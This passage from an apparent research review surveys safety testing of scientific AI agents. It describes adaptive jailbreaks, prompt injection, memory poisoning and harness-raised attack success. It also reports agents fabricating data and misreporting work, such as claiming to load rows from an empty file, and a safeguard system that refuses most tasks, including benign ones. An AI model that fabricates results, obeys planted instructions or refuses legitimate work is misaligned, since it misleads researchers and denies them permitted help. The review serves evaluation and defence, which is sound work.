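The team then let the models try up to three times to repair each crashed run. Of the 111 crashed scripts, 61 ran to the end after repair, but only six gave correct results. Another 39 produced silent errors, which raised the total from 27 to 66. With the validated tools, silent errors stayed at eight.

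When a program crashes, the user at least knows that something is wrong. The models could fix whatever caused the error message, but nothing prompted them to fix a bad scientific method. Using better models didn't solve this problem, as the three strongest produced 26 of the 39 new silent errors.

Asking a second model to check the work may not help either, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. On one task, five of the six models averaged daily river flows into monthly ones before looking for extremes, which smooths out the peaks.

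The rise from 5% to 82% comes from this one study, and the size of the rise depends partly on how the team set up the comparison. A run counted as correct only if its numbers matched the reference answer exactly. In the journal's public discussion of *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (2026), one referee asked whether some of the "silent errors" were rounding differences or equally valid methods. Even if all 27 were, the success rate for the models' own scripts would rise only to 21%, because most failures were crashes.

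The same referee raised two stronger objections. If the reference answers came from the same tools, a mistake in a tool would go unnoticed. If the models writing scripts couldn't call those tools, the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of using good existing code from the benefit of forbidding anything else.

Validated tools also don't prevent a model from choosing the wrong settings. All eight silent errors with the tools involved wrong settings, and all came from o4-mini, a small model. In the water-balance task, it treated "1985–1989" as two separate years instead of a five-year period.

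Other benchmarks suggest that settings are a common weak point. With GPT-5, Earth-Agent scored 69% for using the necessary tools but only 26% for matching the experts' tools and settings. Some of those mismatches must have been harmless, since it got 66% of the final answers right. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) cites a more worrying result from TerraBench, a set of 403 Earth-science tasks. Agents were much better at picking tools than at getting the numbers right, and more than 84% of their numerical results fell outside the accepted tolerance. Giving an agent good tools therefore doesn't guarantee that other teams will reach 82%.

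### Twenty-eight incidents

Kuznetsov and colleagues also published a catalogue of 28 incidents from four agent systems their own group had built. The catalogue shows that these failures happen outside benchmarks, but not how common they are, because the group chose incidents that they could trace to a record and that illustrated a type of failure.

In one incident, agents that couldn't download climate data used random numbers instead and gave them names that made them look like real model output. In another, a search for past disasters found no results for a coastal city prone to storm surges. The source had gaps in its location data, but someone reading the agent's answer could easily have concluded that the city was safe.

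Some of the incidents began with ordinary programming mistakes. For more than two years, one system swapped latitude and longitude when looking up local wildlife. When this produced a deep-sea fish for an inland garden, the language model's output described the fish as a sign that the sea was nearby. This explanation made the mistake harder to spot, and the wrong answers repeatedly passed casual review.

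Checking an agent's claims against its work can catch some of these problems. *HydroMind* (2026), which describes a river-modelling system, recalculated the differences that agents reported, using the agents' own code and predictions, and read the code to see whether it made the comparison the agent described. This should catch misreported results, but it is less likely to catch bad input data, because the recalculated figure would be wrong in the same way.

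### The AWARE proposal

Kuznetsov and colleagues want to address the problem earlier, in the data. Many scientific archives already follow the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. But a dataset can meet all four principles and still mislead an agent, because experts often know things about the data that nobody has written down in a form software can use. AWARE adds five requirements.

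| Requirement | What the dataset should provide |
|---|---|
| Actionable | Licences, access and other essentials that software can handle without a person clicking through a website |
| Well-described | Checked units, variable names, calendars and details of the grid |
| Auditable | A fixed version and a record of where the data came from |
| Recipe-equipped | Working code for loading the data and handling it correctly |
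| Epistemically labelled | A statement of whether the data are observed, simulated or a mixture, and what they can validly be compared with |

In the river-basin case, the recipe would have given the agent the rule for weighting by land. The last requirement deals with a subtler mistake from the catalogue. An agent system subtracted a reconstruction of past weather from a simulation of the future and presented the difference as climate change, but part of the difference was the simulation's bias. Neither dataset contained an error, but the comparison was invalid, and only a review caught the problem.

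AWARE is still a proposal. The paper suggests testing it by giving the same agent ordinary and enriched versions of the same data and counting the silent errors. This would be a fair test. The paper also acknowledges that AWARE would create a new security risk. If datasets come with code for agents to run, an attacker could tamper with that code, so the paper recommends digitally signing the code and running it in isolation.

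### An attack on a satellite-data agent

At least one geoscience team has tested its agent against attacks. *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval* (Gao, Cumming and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turns a conversation into a request for images from SkyWatch, a satellite-data platform. The team tested the agent with PyRIT, Microsoft's general-purpose software for automated red teaming, and defended it with Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit.

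One language model carried out these adaptive attacks over five turns, and another scored them from 0 to 1. The team set the threshold for a successful attack at 0.8. The attacks had three objectives: to make the agent send faulty, excessive or harmful requests to the data service, to draw it into an abusive tone or a forbidden subject, and to lead it away from its task.

| Attack objective | Mean score | Maximum score | Most attacks that could have reached 0.8 |
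|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating data requests | 0.091 | 1.0 | 11% |
| Inappropriate tone or subject | 0.224 | 0.8 | 28% |
| Going off topic | 0.190 | 1.0 | 24% |

These scores are for an agent with safety instructions in its prompt but no separate guardrail. Gao and colleagues don't give an attack success rate, but scores can't be negative, so a mean of 0.091 implies that at most 11% of the attacks (0.091/0.8) reached the 0.8 threshold. The true share is probably lower, because at least half of the attacks on each objective scored zero.

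The rare successes in the first row are the most serious, because the agent put harmful settings into its requests to the data service. The earliest came on the fourth turn, so a test with single messages would have missed them. The attacker knew the format of the agent's requests, which an outsider might not. But the team mostly used a cheap model as the attacker, and a stronger one was better at manipulating requests.

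Every attack scored zero with the NeMo guardrail on. But the team found conversations with the guardrail "overly rigid" and ran the rest of the tests without it. They don't report how many legitimate requests it blocked, so the zero scores are as hard to interpret as a high refusal rate is in biology.

### Does misuse matter less here?

Two of those three objectives concern manners and staying on topic, which matter to any company with a public chatbot. None of them measures whether the agent would supply images to a stalker. Yet when the team read the conversations, they found that successful attackers often used role play that moved from requests for location data to surveillance, stalking, crime or military action, which is the misuse most specific to satellite data.

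Misuse probably matters less in climate analysis than in chemistry or biology. ClimAgent uses public weather and climate data, and a better estimate of past rainfall would help an attacker very little. Disinformation is a more realistic worry, but people can spread false claims about the climate without running an analysis.

Earth-Agent can find objects in satellite images, which could help a rescue team after a flood but could also help someone carry out surveillance. Much of the imagery is already public, but searching thousands of images by hand takes a long time, and an agent removes that obstacle.

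Critical infrastructure raises a similar concern. *A Topology-Guided GeoAI Agentic Framework for Urban Flood Screening* (2026) describes an agent that looks for the places in a city most at risk of flooding. For College Park, it combined data on 5,936 sections of stormwater pipe, 12,138 roads and 20,948 buildings. A ranking of weak points helps the city's engineers, but it might also help a saboteur. How much it would add to what a saboteur could already find is unknown, and accuracy tests can't measure that. Biologists have at least run trials of how much AI helps novices. For imagery and infrastructure, the case that misuse has been studied too little is therefore stronger than the case that it doesn't matter.

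In disaster response, ordinary error may be a bigger danger than an attack. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) describes a flood-forecasting agent that predicted peak flow acceptably in 12 of 21 floods in a humid river basin, but in none of eight in a semi-arid one. Its developers warn that their settings may not work elsewhere unless they are adapted to the local river. An emergency manager who relied on the agent in the semi-arid basin could send help to the wrong place.

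Human checks can reduce this danger. The urban flood agent has three checkpoints where people review its thresholds, its ranking of flood-prone areas and the wording of its recommendations. A reviewer who knows the city might well notice an absurd ranking, but is much less likely to notice a missing weight in the calculation behind it.

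## Which red-teaming methods have spread to the sciences, and which have not?

Researchers have rebuilt most red-teaming methods around chemicals, pathogens or patients before using them in the sciences, which has slowed the methods' spread. One team instead used Microsoft's general-purpose red-teaming software to attack its own satellite-data agent. Fixed lists of questions came first and have spread furthest. Most attacks on working agents date from 2025 and 2026.

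### Static benchmarks

General safety benchmarks sort harm into broad categories. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025), a plan for evaluating AI research assistants at Argonne National Laboratory, gives the example of SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in seven categories such as bias and toxicity. These categories are little help to a chemist who wants to know whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent. Cappello and colleagues found few safety tests for scientific uses.

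The earliest scientific version appears to be SciMT, the chemistry test set that He and colleagues first posted in December 2023. A language model drafted harmful requests from a few examples, which the team then edited by hand. For the dangerous chemicals, the team used the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), the international scheme behind the warning symbols on chemical bottles.

*ChemSafetyBench* is much larger, with over 30,000 test items on the properties of chemicals, their acceptable uses and their synthesis. The items combine more than 500 templates with about 1,700 substances, most of them from legal lists such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, the US Controlled Substances Act and the EU's chemical restrictions. To grade an answer about synthesis, GPT-4o picks out the chemicals in it, a separate tool looks up their GHS hazard classes, and GPT-4o then scores the answer using those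 classes. This makes the grade depend less on GPT-4o's own knowledge of chemistry.

The models, all from 2024 or earlier, did little better than guessing on properties and uses. Vicuna, a small model, scored surprisingly well but did badly on synthesis. The developers attributed its good scores to a lucky bias in its guesses.

*SoSBench* (2025) covers chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. Its developers took terms that US regulations classify as hazardous and replaced them with specialist synonyms, so a model needs some scientific knowledge to recognise the danger. They used a language model to help expand this material into 3,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful responses to 84.9% of the prompts and GPT-4.1 to 50.3%, though newer models have since replaced both.

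These benchmarks base their definition of harm on regulations, so developers can't easily dispute it. But regulations, like ChemCrow's list check, can miss new compounds, and they cover dangerous substances rather than dangerous questions.

*SafeSci* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) separates safety knowledge, which a model should share accurately, from risk, where it should refuse. Its working rule is that a model shouldn't refuse to give information that anyone can find on a public website or in a public dataset. This rule protects toxicologists from needless refusals, but it suits chatbots better than agents, because an agent can gather scattered public facts and turn them into a plan.

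SafeSci's test set has more than 250,000 queries in seven fields: chemistry, biology, medicine, materials, engineering, physics and psychology. Only about 42,000 of them, roughly one in six, concern risk. A single knowledge task, predicting whether a protein is toxic, accounts for another 40,000. Of the 24 models that Zhu and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Pro did best on knowledge, with 80% correct. On risk, the highest safety rate was 65%, for Grok 4 with reasoning, and the lowest was 16%, for Llama 4.

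Zhu and colleagues used only questions with definite answers so that they wouldn't have to rely on another model as judge. *SciHazard* (2026) objects that scoring by accuracy measures how much harmful knowledge a model has retained rather than how much danger it poses. The objection is weaker for SafeSci's risk queries, which the model is supposed to refuse. *SciHazard* also reports that standard automated judges don't work for complex science, so there is no easy alternative to scoring by accuracy.

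*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used the same format to test for accidents instead of misuse. It has 765 multiple-choice questions in line with US workplace-safety rules, and 404 laboratory scenarios with 3,128 open questions. In one scenario, a technician mixes chemicals that give off toxic gas while cardboard boxes stand nearby. The AI's answer mentioned the blocked escape route but not the gas.

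GPT-4o got 87% of the text-only multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 70% at identifying the hazards in the scenarios. Recognising a hazard in a list of options is easier than noticing one unprompted, which is what people in a laboratory have to do. Students with safety training averaged 66% on a sample of the multiple-choice questions, though they had to answer from memory.

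Fixed questions can also make a defence look much stronger than it is. *AutoPI* (2026) cites tests of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests, but most let through more than 90% once the attacker adapted. Simply reframing a request can also have some effect. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a filter for biosecurity risks caught 92.0% of harmful requests when testers presented them as legitimate research, so about one in twelve got through.

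General benchmarks have also begun to cover scientific risks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes them among its 94 kinds of risk. Nearly all the models tested did well on familiar kinds of harmful content and much worse on science.

### Tools and whole workflows

An agent can do harm through its tools even if its written answers look harmless. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) dates ToolEmu, an early general test of tool use, to 2023. In ToolEmu, a language model imitates 311 tools, so a dangerous call does no damage.

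*SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced what appears to be the earliest scientific counterpart, SciSafetyBench. It has 240 research tasks, ten for each combination of six fields and four sources of risk. The user intends harm in half of the tasks, either openly or under a pretext. In the rest, the user means well, but the research could have bad side effects or the work itself is hazardous.

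Another 120 tasks involve 30 simulated scientific tools. Each tool has settings, such as the temperature of a chemical reactor. The benchmark specifies which values or combinations are dangerous, so software can check whether an agent has followed a laboratory-safety rule.

SafeScientist is an agent with four monitors, which screen the user's request, the discussion among its component agents, the use of tools and the finished paper. Zhu and colleagues attacked it with disguised requests, a malicious participant in the discussion and a malicious instructor for the experiments. They report that it scored about 35% higher on safety than AI-scientist systems without these safeguards.

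SafeScientist's monitors work separately, so a warning at the planning stage doesn't reach the monitor that checks tools. *SciTrace* adds a shared record of risk that carries each warning to later stages. Certain pairs of warnings, such as dual use and hazardous synthesis, raise the overall risk level further. When the verifier that checks sequences of tool calls flags a new call, the system proposes a safer option, such as a less dangerous bacterium.

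The verifier caught 78.8% of the dangerous sequences that SafeScientist's step-by-step monitor had missed. It also accounted for most of the improvement in safety. With Qwen2.5 as the base model, the shared record alone raised the share of safe tool calls from 78.1% to 79.2%, the verifier alone raised it to 89.7%, and the two together raised it to 92.5%.

But *SciTrace* may achieve some of its safety by refusing too much. With GPT-4o, it rejected 95% of the research tasks, half of which come from well-meaning users. Even if every task it accepted came from that half, it would still have rejected 90% of the well-meaning requests. Some of these may be too dangerous for any agent, but others may only need precautions. SciSafetyBench can't measure over-refusal because it has no harmless tasks.

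General tests have meanwhile become much more realistic. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) copied more than 50 working environments, including Gmail and PayPal. For each of 3,876 attack tasks, they wrote a check for what the agent had changed, such as whether it had moved money. Some agents carried out a harmful action and then refused the request in their final message. A test that scored only that message would have counted this as a refusal. The project took more than 16,000 hours of expert work and $120,000 in model fees, which would be beyond most university laboratories.

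### Attacks that adapt

Adaptive attacks reached chemistry in stages. In 2024, ChemSafetyBench used AutoDAN, a general-purpose program that rewrites requests, to imitate a user who rewords a question after a refusal. In 2026, Lee and colleagues ran PAIR, a general-purpose adaptive attack, on five scientific agents, using 50 harmful chemistry requests from SafeSci. They didn't have to invent the requests or the attack, and other teams could combine existing methods in the same way. Computing time is still an obstacle, so Lee and colleagues ran PAIR only once per configuration.

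Medical researchers changed the method more. In a study by Pan and colleagues, attackers rewrote exam questions until a model gave a wrong answer, instead of rewriting harmful requests until it complied.

In biology, Meng and Zhang included automated red teaming in a system for protecting biomedical models, and *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) catalogues biology agents' weaknesses under adversarial pressure. Lee and colleagues also attacked biomedical agents, but only with chemistry requests, so their results don't show how these agents would respond to a persistent user asking about pathogens.

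In geoscience, the satellite-data team followed up its first study with adaptive attacks on a multi-agent version of the system (Gao, Kotta and colleagues, *Securing Multi-Agent GIS Systems*, 2026).

People also attack general-purpose models in large public contests, which have produced millions of attempts, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The Stanford medical workshop, by comparison, produced a few hundred prompts.

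### Hidden instructions and poisoned memory

A prompt injection is direct when the user types the rogue instruction and indirect when an outsider hides it in material the agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* traces this distinction to papers from 2022 and 2023.

Medical researchers were studying related attacks by June 2024. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (2024) describes tests of malicious prompts and poisoned training data on models that read patient notes. An attack succeeded if it changed a prediction that was positive without the attack. General tests more often check for leaked data or unauthorised actions, so the medical researchers used similar attacks but defined harm differently.

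Scientists have also extended work on prompt injection to images. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* notes that attackers can hide instructions in a picture or its metadata. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) studied the same threat in surgery in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*.

Prompt-injection tests reached chemistry in 2026 with *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench*, whose simulated attackers can plant text in an agent's tool results or memory. In geoscience, Gao and colleagues tried only direct injections, in which attackers posed as auditors or developers and asked for the system's instructions and passwords. Every attempt failed. The team plans to study injections hidden in the metadata of maps and images in future research.

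Agents that save notes from earlier sessions are vulnerable to memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants a false note that can mislead later users. General research on this attack includes AgentPoison (2024) and MINJA (2025). MINJA showed that a user with no special access could plant such notes.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) examines the threat to agents that search health records. A false note in an agent's memory could link one patient's identifier to another patient's record, and a doctor might then prescribe the wrong drug. Earlier experiments often started with an almost empty memory. In a busy hospital, the agent could retrieve many genuine notes instead of the false one, so those experiments may overstate the danger.

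### Does the agent cheat?

An agent can also misreport its own work when nobody is attacking it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examines two AI-scientist systems for four such problems, including choosing convenient benchmarks and reporting results selectively. The paper warns that agents in other fields may have problems of their own.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) applied this kind of test to several sciences, including biomedicine, ecology, geophysics and computational chemistry. It gave an agent 33 tasks that the agent could not complete honestly. In one task, a file of machine readings had column headings but no data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature and wrote a maintenance schedule.

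Seven models attempted every task, for a total of 231 runs. Human reviewers found explicit misconduct in 36 runs (15.6%), and either misconduct or flawed work in 34.2%. Claude committed misconduct in one task and Kimi 2.5 in 12. All seven models invented data when some were missing, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it.

Yang and colleagues then removed the pressure to finish from the instructions. Undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models made up data just as often as before. Better instructions may therefore make an agent more honest about inventing data without stopping it from inventing data.

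Every task was a trap, so 34.2% isn't the rate for ordinary research, and an agent that always gave up would have passed. Yang and colleagues also used a bare agent with general tools rather than one built by chemists or biologists. But the problem also appeared in another benchmark, cited in *Beyond fabrication* (2026), where coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases its developers inspected.

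### How far each method has spread

The table gives examples of each method in the four fields. "None found" means a search found no example, and "unknown" means the question is open.

| Method | Chemistry | Biology | Medicine | Geoscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark | He and colleagues; *ChemSafetyBench* | *SoSBench*; SafeSci, by Zhu and colleagues | *SoSBench*; SafeSci, by Zhu and colleagues | Unknown |
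| Test of tools or workflow | SciSafetyBench, by Zhu and colleagues; *SciTrace* | SciSafetyBench, by Zhu and colleagues; *SciTrace* | SciSafetyBench, by Zhu and colleagues; Ghafouri | Manipulated data requests, in Gao and colleagues' first study |
| Automated or adaptive attack | Lee and colleagues | Meng and Zhang | Pan and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
| Prompt injection | *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* | A related attack through a malicious agent, by Zhu and colleagues | Lee and colleagues, on medical advice | Direct: Gao and colleagues. Hidden in data: none found |
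| Poisoned memory | *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* | Unknown | *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* | Unknown |
| Cheating by the agent | Yang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |

A filled cell means that at least one team has tried the method, not that it is common. Some cells are based on very few tasks. SciSafetyBench has only 40 research tasks per field, and Yang and colleagues used 33 tasks across at least seven fields.

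### What agent builders use

Most of the tests in the table come from researchers who study other people's systems. SoSBench and SafeSci test language models rather than finished scientific agents. LabSafety Bench includes some results for ChemCrow, whose tools didn't consistently improve its answers.

Builders have more often written their own tests, as the Coscientist, CRISPR-GPT and Google Co-Scientist teams did. Coscientist's developers had little choice, because no scientific benchmark of this kind was available at the time. Unlike most builders, the satellite-data team used a standard red-teaming tool.

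So far, the clearest reuse of the scientific benchmarks is by other safety researchers. Lee and colleagues took their requests from SafeSci, and SciTrace used SafeScientist's software and benchmark. This reuse makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't show that chemists or biologists have adopted the tests for their own agents.

Builders' safeguards are also uneven. In *SafeScientist*, Zhu and colleagues compared five earlier AI research systems. All five had some form of ethics review and two screened users' requests, but none had a defence against malicious agents or unsafe tool use. The team had a stake in the comparison because it was presenting a system with all of these features. The pattern is still plausible, since scientists are used to reviewing finished papers but not to defending one software agent against another.

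### Audits, incident reports and retesting

Outsiders have tested several scientific agents. Lee and colleagues attacked five, and He and colleagues tested ChemCrow with SciMT. The creators of two biology agents, Biomni and K-Dense, received the findings of *BioVeil MATRIX* before publication. In these research projects, the researchers chose what to test. In a full audit, the examiner would also see the builder's records, and the builder would have to respond to the findings. It is unknown whether any builder of a scientific agent has agreed to such an audit.

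Many systems would be hard to audit from public material. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems, mostly from AI research but including ChemCrow. Developers had released the code for 20 systems (83%), but had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a particular run for only nine (38%).

Incident reports seem to depend on volunteers. For example, Kuznetsov and colleagues catalogued 28 failures, but only in systems that their own group built. Other teams may keep similar lists privately, so nobody else can learn from them about a faulty data source or a common mistake.

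Lee and colleagues recommend that builders retest an agent whenever they change its base model, instructions, tools or control software. This is demanding, because AI companies release new models every few months. For hospitals, *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* likewise recommends continued protection after a model goes into use.

Gao and colleagues retested their agent after using software to improve its instructions. They ran eight types of attack 100 times each before and after the change. Attempts to draw the agent off topic succeeded 77% of the time before and 66% after. The success rate of attempts to make it accept impossible image requests rose from 29% to 31%. With only 100 attacks of each type on each version, even the 11-point improvement could be due to chance.

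## Does a safe language model stay safe inside a scientific agent?

Most scientific agents run on a base model that its maker has already trained to refuse dangerous requests. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues tested five scientific agents and found that they often did not inherit these refusals, especially when an attacker kept trying. Builders therefore can't rely on choosing a cautious model to make an agent safe.

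### The same model with and without a harness

The five harnesses were the chemistry agents CACTUS and ChemToolAgent, the biomedical agents Biomni and STELLA, and DrugAgent, which automates programming for drug discovery. Lee and colleagues ran each one on four OpenAI models. They gave the same 50 harmful chemistry requests from SafeSci to each agent and to its base model alone. The base model is the control, so a consistent difference between it and the agent must come from the harness.

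Each system received the requests in four forms: as written, in a role play, in a simple rewording, and through the adaptive attack PAIR. For PAIR, the judges scored the three best attempts from a single search and counted the attack as successful if any of them produced a harmful answer.

The main result is the change in attack success rate (ASR):

ΔASR = ASR of the agent − ASR of the base model alone

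A positive value means harmful answers became more common inside the harness. Under PAIR, GPT-5.5 gave harmful answers to 1 of the 50 requests (2%) on its own and to 30 (60%) inside CACTUS, a change of 58 percentage points.

The table gives the attack success rates for direct requests and then for PAIR.

| System | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 2%, 56% | 4%, 2% | 10%, 10% | 4%, 2% |
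| CACTUS | 4%, 36% | 8%, 60% | 14%, 66% | 2%, 24% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20%, 76% | 8%, 60% | 10%, 42% | 4%, 26% |
| Biomni | 24%, 76% | 14%, 56% | 8%, 50% | 4%, 28% |
| STELLA | 2%, 62% | 4%, 54% | 8%, 50% | 2%, 30% |
| DrugAgent | 72%, 58% | 50%, 38% | 28%, 28% | 4%, 8% |

Some harnesses made the model less safe even when nobody disguised the request. Without a harness, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to one direct request. It gave harmful answers to 10 in ChemToolAgent, 12 in Biomni and 36 in DrugAgent.

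### How much of this could be chance?

With only 50 requests, each rate is uncertain. For GPT-5.5 under PAIR, the 95% confidence interval is 0.4% to 10.5% for the model alone and 46% to 72% for the model in CACTUS. Both systems received the same requests, so at least 29 of the 50 went from a harmless result to a harmful one, and at most one went the other way. Luck in the choice of requests can't plausibly explain such a large difference.

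Many of the smaller differences could be chance, because a single request changes a rate by two percentage points. Some also depend on how successes are counted. With GPT-5.6-Luna and reworded requests, STELLA's rate is 4 points higher than the base model's if one harmful answer in three tries counts as a success, but 4 points lower if the three tries are averaged.

The confidence intervals also leave out the variation between PAIR runs. PAIR was run only once per system, and a second search might have found better or worse attacks. The result for GPT-5.5 alone looks odd because PAIR succeeded on 2% of requests, while the role play succeeded on 20% and the simple rewording on 26%. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a fixed rewording, so the 2% probably understates how vulnerable the model is.

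It may be fairer to compare each system's worst result across all four forms, since a determined attacker could try them all. By that measure, GPT-5.5 scores 26% alone and between 52% and 60% in the five harnesses. The gain in CACTUS falls from 58 points to 34, which is still large. The agent's worst result is higher than the base model's in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and harness, equal in one and lower in one.

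### Where the harness made little difference

The exception is CACTUS with GPT-5.2. PAIR succeeded on 56% of requests to the model alone and 36% of requests to the agent, while explicit refusals rose from 10% to 40%. CACTUS also lowered the success rate of the simple rewording on all four models.

STELLA didn't increase compliance with direct requests on any model. With GPT-5.2, it also raised the score on 50 difficult science questions from 62% to 76%, so a harness can make a model more capable without making it comply with more direct requests. But under PAIR, where the attacker adapts, STELLA's compliance rate was 6 to 52 points higher than the base model's on all four models.

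The newest model, GPT-6-Luna, gave harmful answers to only one or two of the 50 direct requests, whether alone or in any harness. PAIR succeeded once against the model alone, but four times in DrugAgent and 12 to 15 times in each of the other four harnesses. The increase in DrugAgent could be due to chance, but the larger increases probably aren't.

Refusals explain only part of GPT-6-Luna's low rate on direct requests. On average, it explicitly refused 46% of them when it ran alone and only 9% in DrugAgent. Most of DrugAgent's answers were therefore neither refusals nor, according to the judges, harmful. Some may have been incomplete or chemically wrong. Lee and colleagues warn that technical mistakes are unlikely to keep people safe as models improve.

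### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment covers only requests to make a compound more harmful, so it can't show how these agents would handle a question about a pathogen or a dangerous laboratory procedure. All four base models also come from one company, and models trained differently might be more or less safe in the same harnesses.

The judging is another weak point. All three judges ran on GPT-5.5, which was also one of the models under test, and no chemist checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The lack of an expert check matters most for DrugAgent. With GPT-5.2, it had the highest rate on direct requests, 72%, but it answered only 28% of the science questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. Some of its harmful answers may therefore be useless to an attacker, though they still show that the agent complied with the requests.

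The experiment also does not show which part of a harness causes the change. Tools are an obvious possible cause, so Lee and colleagues switched off some components and ran PAIR again.

| Configuration | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 2% | 2% |
| STELLA, complete | 54% | 30% |
| STELLA without external tools | 52% | 28% |
| STELLA without memory | 56% | 34% |
| Biomni, complete | 56% | 28% |
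| Biomni without tools | 60% | 22% |

Removing tools or memory made little difference, so the cause may be the instructions or how the harness divides the work. But the parts are hard to separate. STELLA, for example, needs its code interpreter to produce a final answer, so it stayed on when the other tools were off.

Another experiment tested whether access to a tool makes a model less safe. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older open models the same banking requests with and without a tool for transferring money. Without the tool, Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules. With it, the model broke or tried to break the transfer limit in up to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. But a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer, so part of the difference comes from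 the experiment's design. The result shows that refusals in a chat don't guarantee safe actions, but it doesn't explain why a chemistry agent writes more harmful answers.

Search results may make a model less safe even when nobody is attacking it. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared small models with and without retrieval, in the absence of any attack. On one set of harmful requests, a small Qwen model refused 96% on its own and 55% when it could search the web. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), a study of web retrieval, the harmful material came from the model, not from the pages it retrieved.

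The AI company's own filter may also affect refusals. Wintermute and colleagues found that such filters caused most of the refusals in their biology tests. These filters seem to react to surface wording. A harness surrounds the user's request with other text and may rephrase it, which could change whether a filter reacts. Lee and colleagues detected refusals by keyword, so we can't tell from their figures whether a filter or the model refused.

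### Do other comparisons agree?

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides the best evidence that a harness may do little harm to a model's safety. Gringras tested six models alone and in three simple harnesses, with 60,112 scored answers and an analysis plan registered in advance. In a ReAct loop, and in a harness where a second copy of the model criticised the first answer, the average safety score fell by less than one percentage point. In the third harness, which split each question into parts, it fell by 7.3 points. Gringras links that fall to multiple-choice questions losing their answer options when they were split.

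These results are compatible with the large increases in the chemistry experiment, because the two studies measured different things. Gringras tested for bias, truthfulness, flattery and the handling of sensitive prompts, and only 125 of his 2,617 test items were requests that a model should refuse. His ReAct agent had only a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, and it used a tool in about a quarter of its runs. He also did not use adaptive attacks.

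Gringras's averages combine very different results from individual models. On the flattery test, the harness that split up questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. He found that counting refusals by keyword would have changed four of his five exploratory findings, sometimes reversing them. The keyword-based refusal rates for the chemistry agents are therefore best read as approximate.

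Studies of general-purpose agents find that safety depends on the combination of model and harness. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, hid malicious instructions in material that agents had to read for ordinary office and computing tasks. With the model GLM-5.2, the attacks succeeded in 54.7% of runs in the harness OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. Swapping the harness can also change which model looks safer. In OpenClaw, attacks succeeded less often against MiniMax M3 than against GLM-5.2 (31.2% versus 54.7%), but in Nanobot they succeeded more often (26.8% versus 12.6%). Bai and colleagues didn't test the models without a harness, so these figures don't show how adding one affects safety.

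Completing a task does not show that an agent acted safely. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of four harnesses and five models on 328 office tasks with planted risks. In 66% of the 6,560 runs, the agent completed the task and also did something unsafe.

The closest comparison in biology provides weaker evidence. *BioVeil MATRIX* reports a test of two biology agents, Biomni and K-Dense, on ten misuse-related prompts each. All 20 answers reached the top two levels of a four-level harm scale, compared with 7 of 30 from three chatbots. But the second-highest level covers abstract outlines with no practical instructions. The gap is much smaller at the highest level, which 10 of the 20 agent answers and 7 of the 30 chatbot answers reached. Five of those seven came from Grok 4.1. The researchers used the agents' public web versions and couldn't inspect their inner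 workings, so they couldn't establish that the harnesses caused the gap.

*BioVeil MATRIX* also includes a cleaner test, which runs the same Biomni model alone and inside the Biomni agent. The model scored 74.6% alone and 78.5% inside the agent on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. These questions measure what the system knows, not whether it refuses harmful requests. If the agent refuses no more often than the model alone, it could give a malicious user slightly better help.

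### Complete procedures in a simulated workflow

Someone misusing an agent would need more than a harmful suggestion for changing a molecule. *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* is stricter and counts an attack as successful only if the agent's final answer gives a complete procedure for making something hazardous. Materials researchers at the Shanghai Institute of Ceramics built it with AI researchers at several other Chinese institutions.

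The benchmark has 432 cases, one for each combination of eight classes of hazard, three research settings and 18 valid pairings of an attack with a set of tools. Four base models attempted every case in the same ReAct harness, for 1,728 runs in total. The agents released a complete hazardous procedure in 442 runs (25.6%). The rate ranged from 8.6% with Gemini 3 Flash to 36.8% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

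| Class of attack | What the attacker does | Complete procedures released |
|---|---|---|
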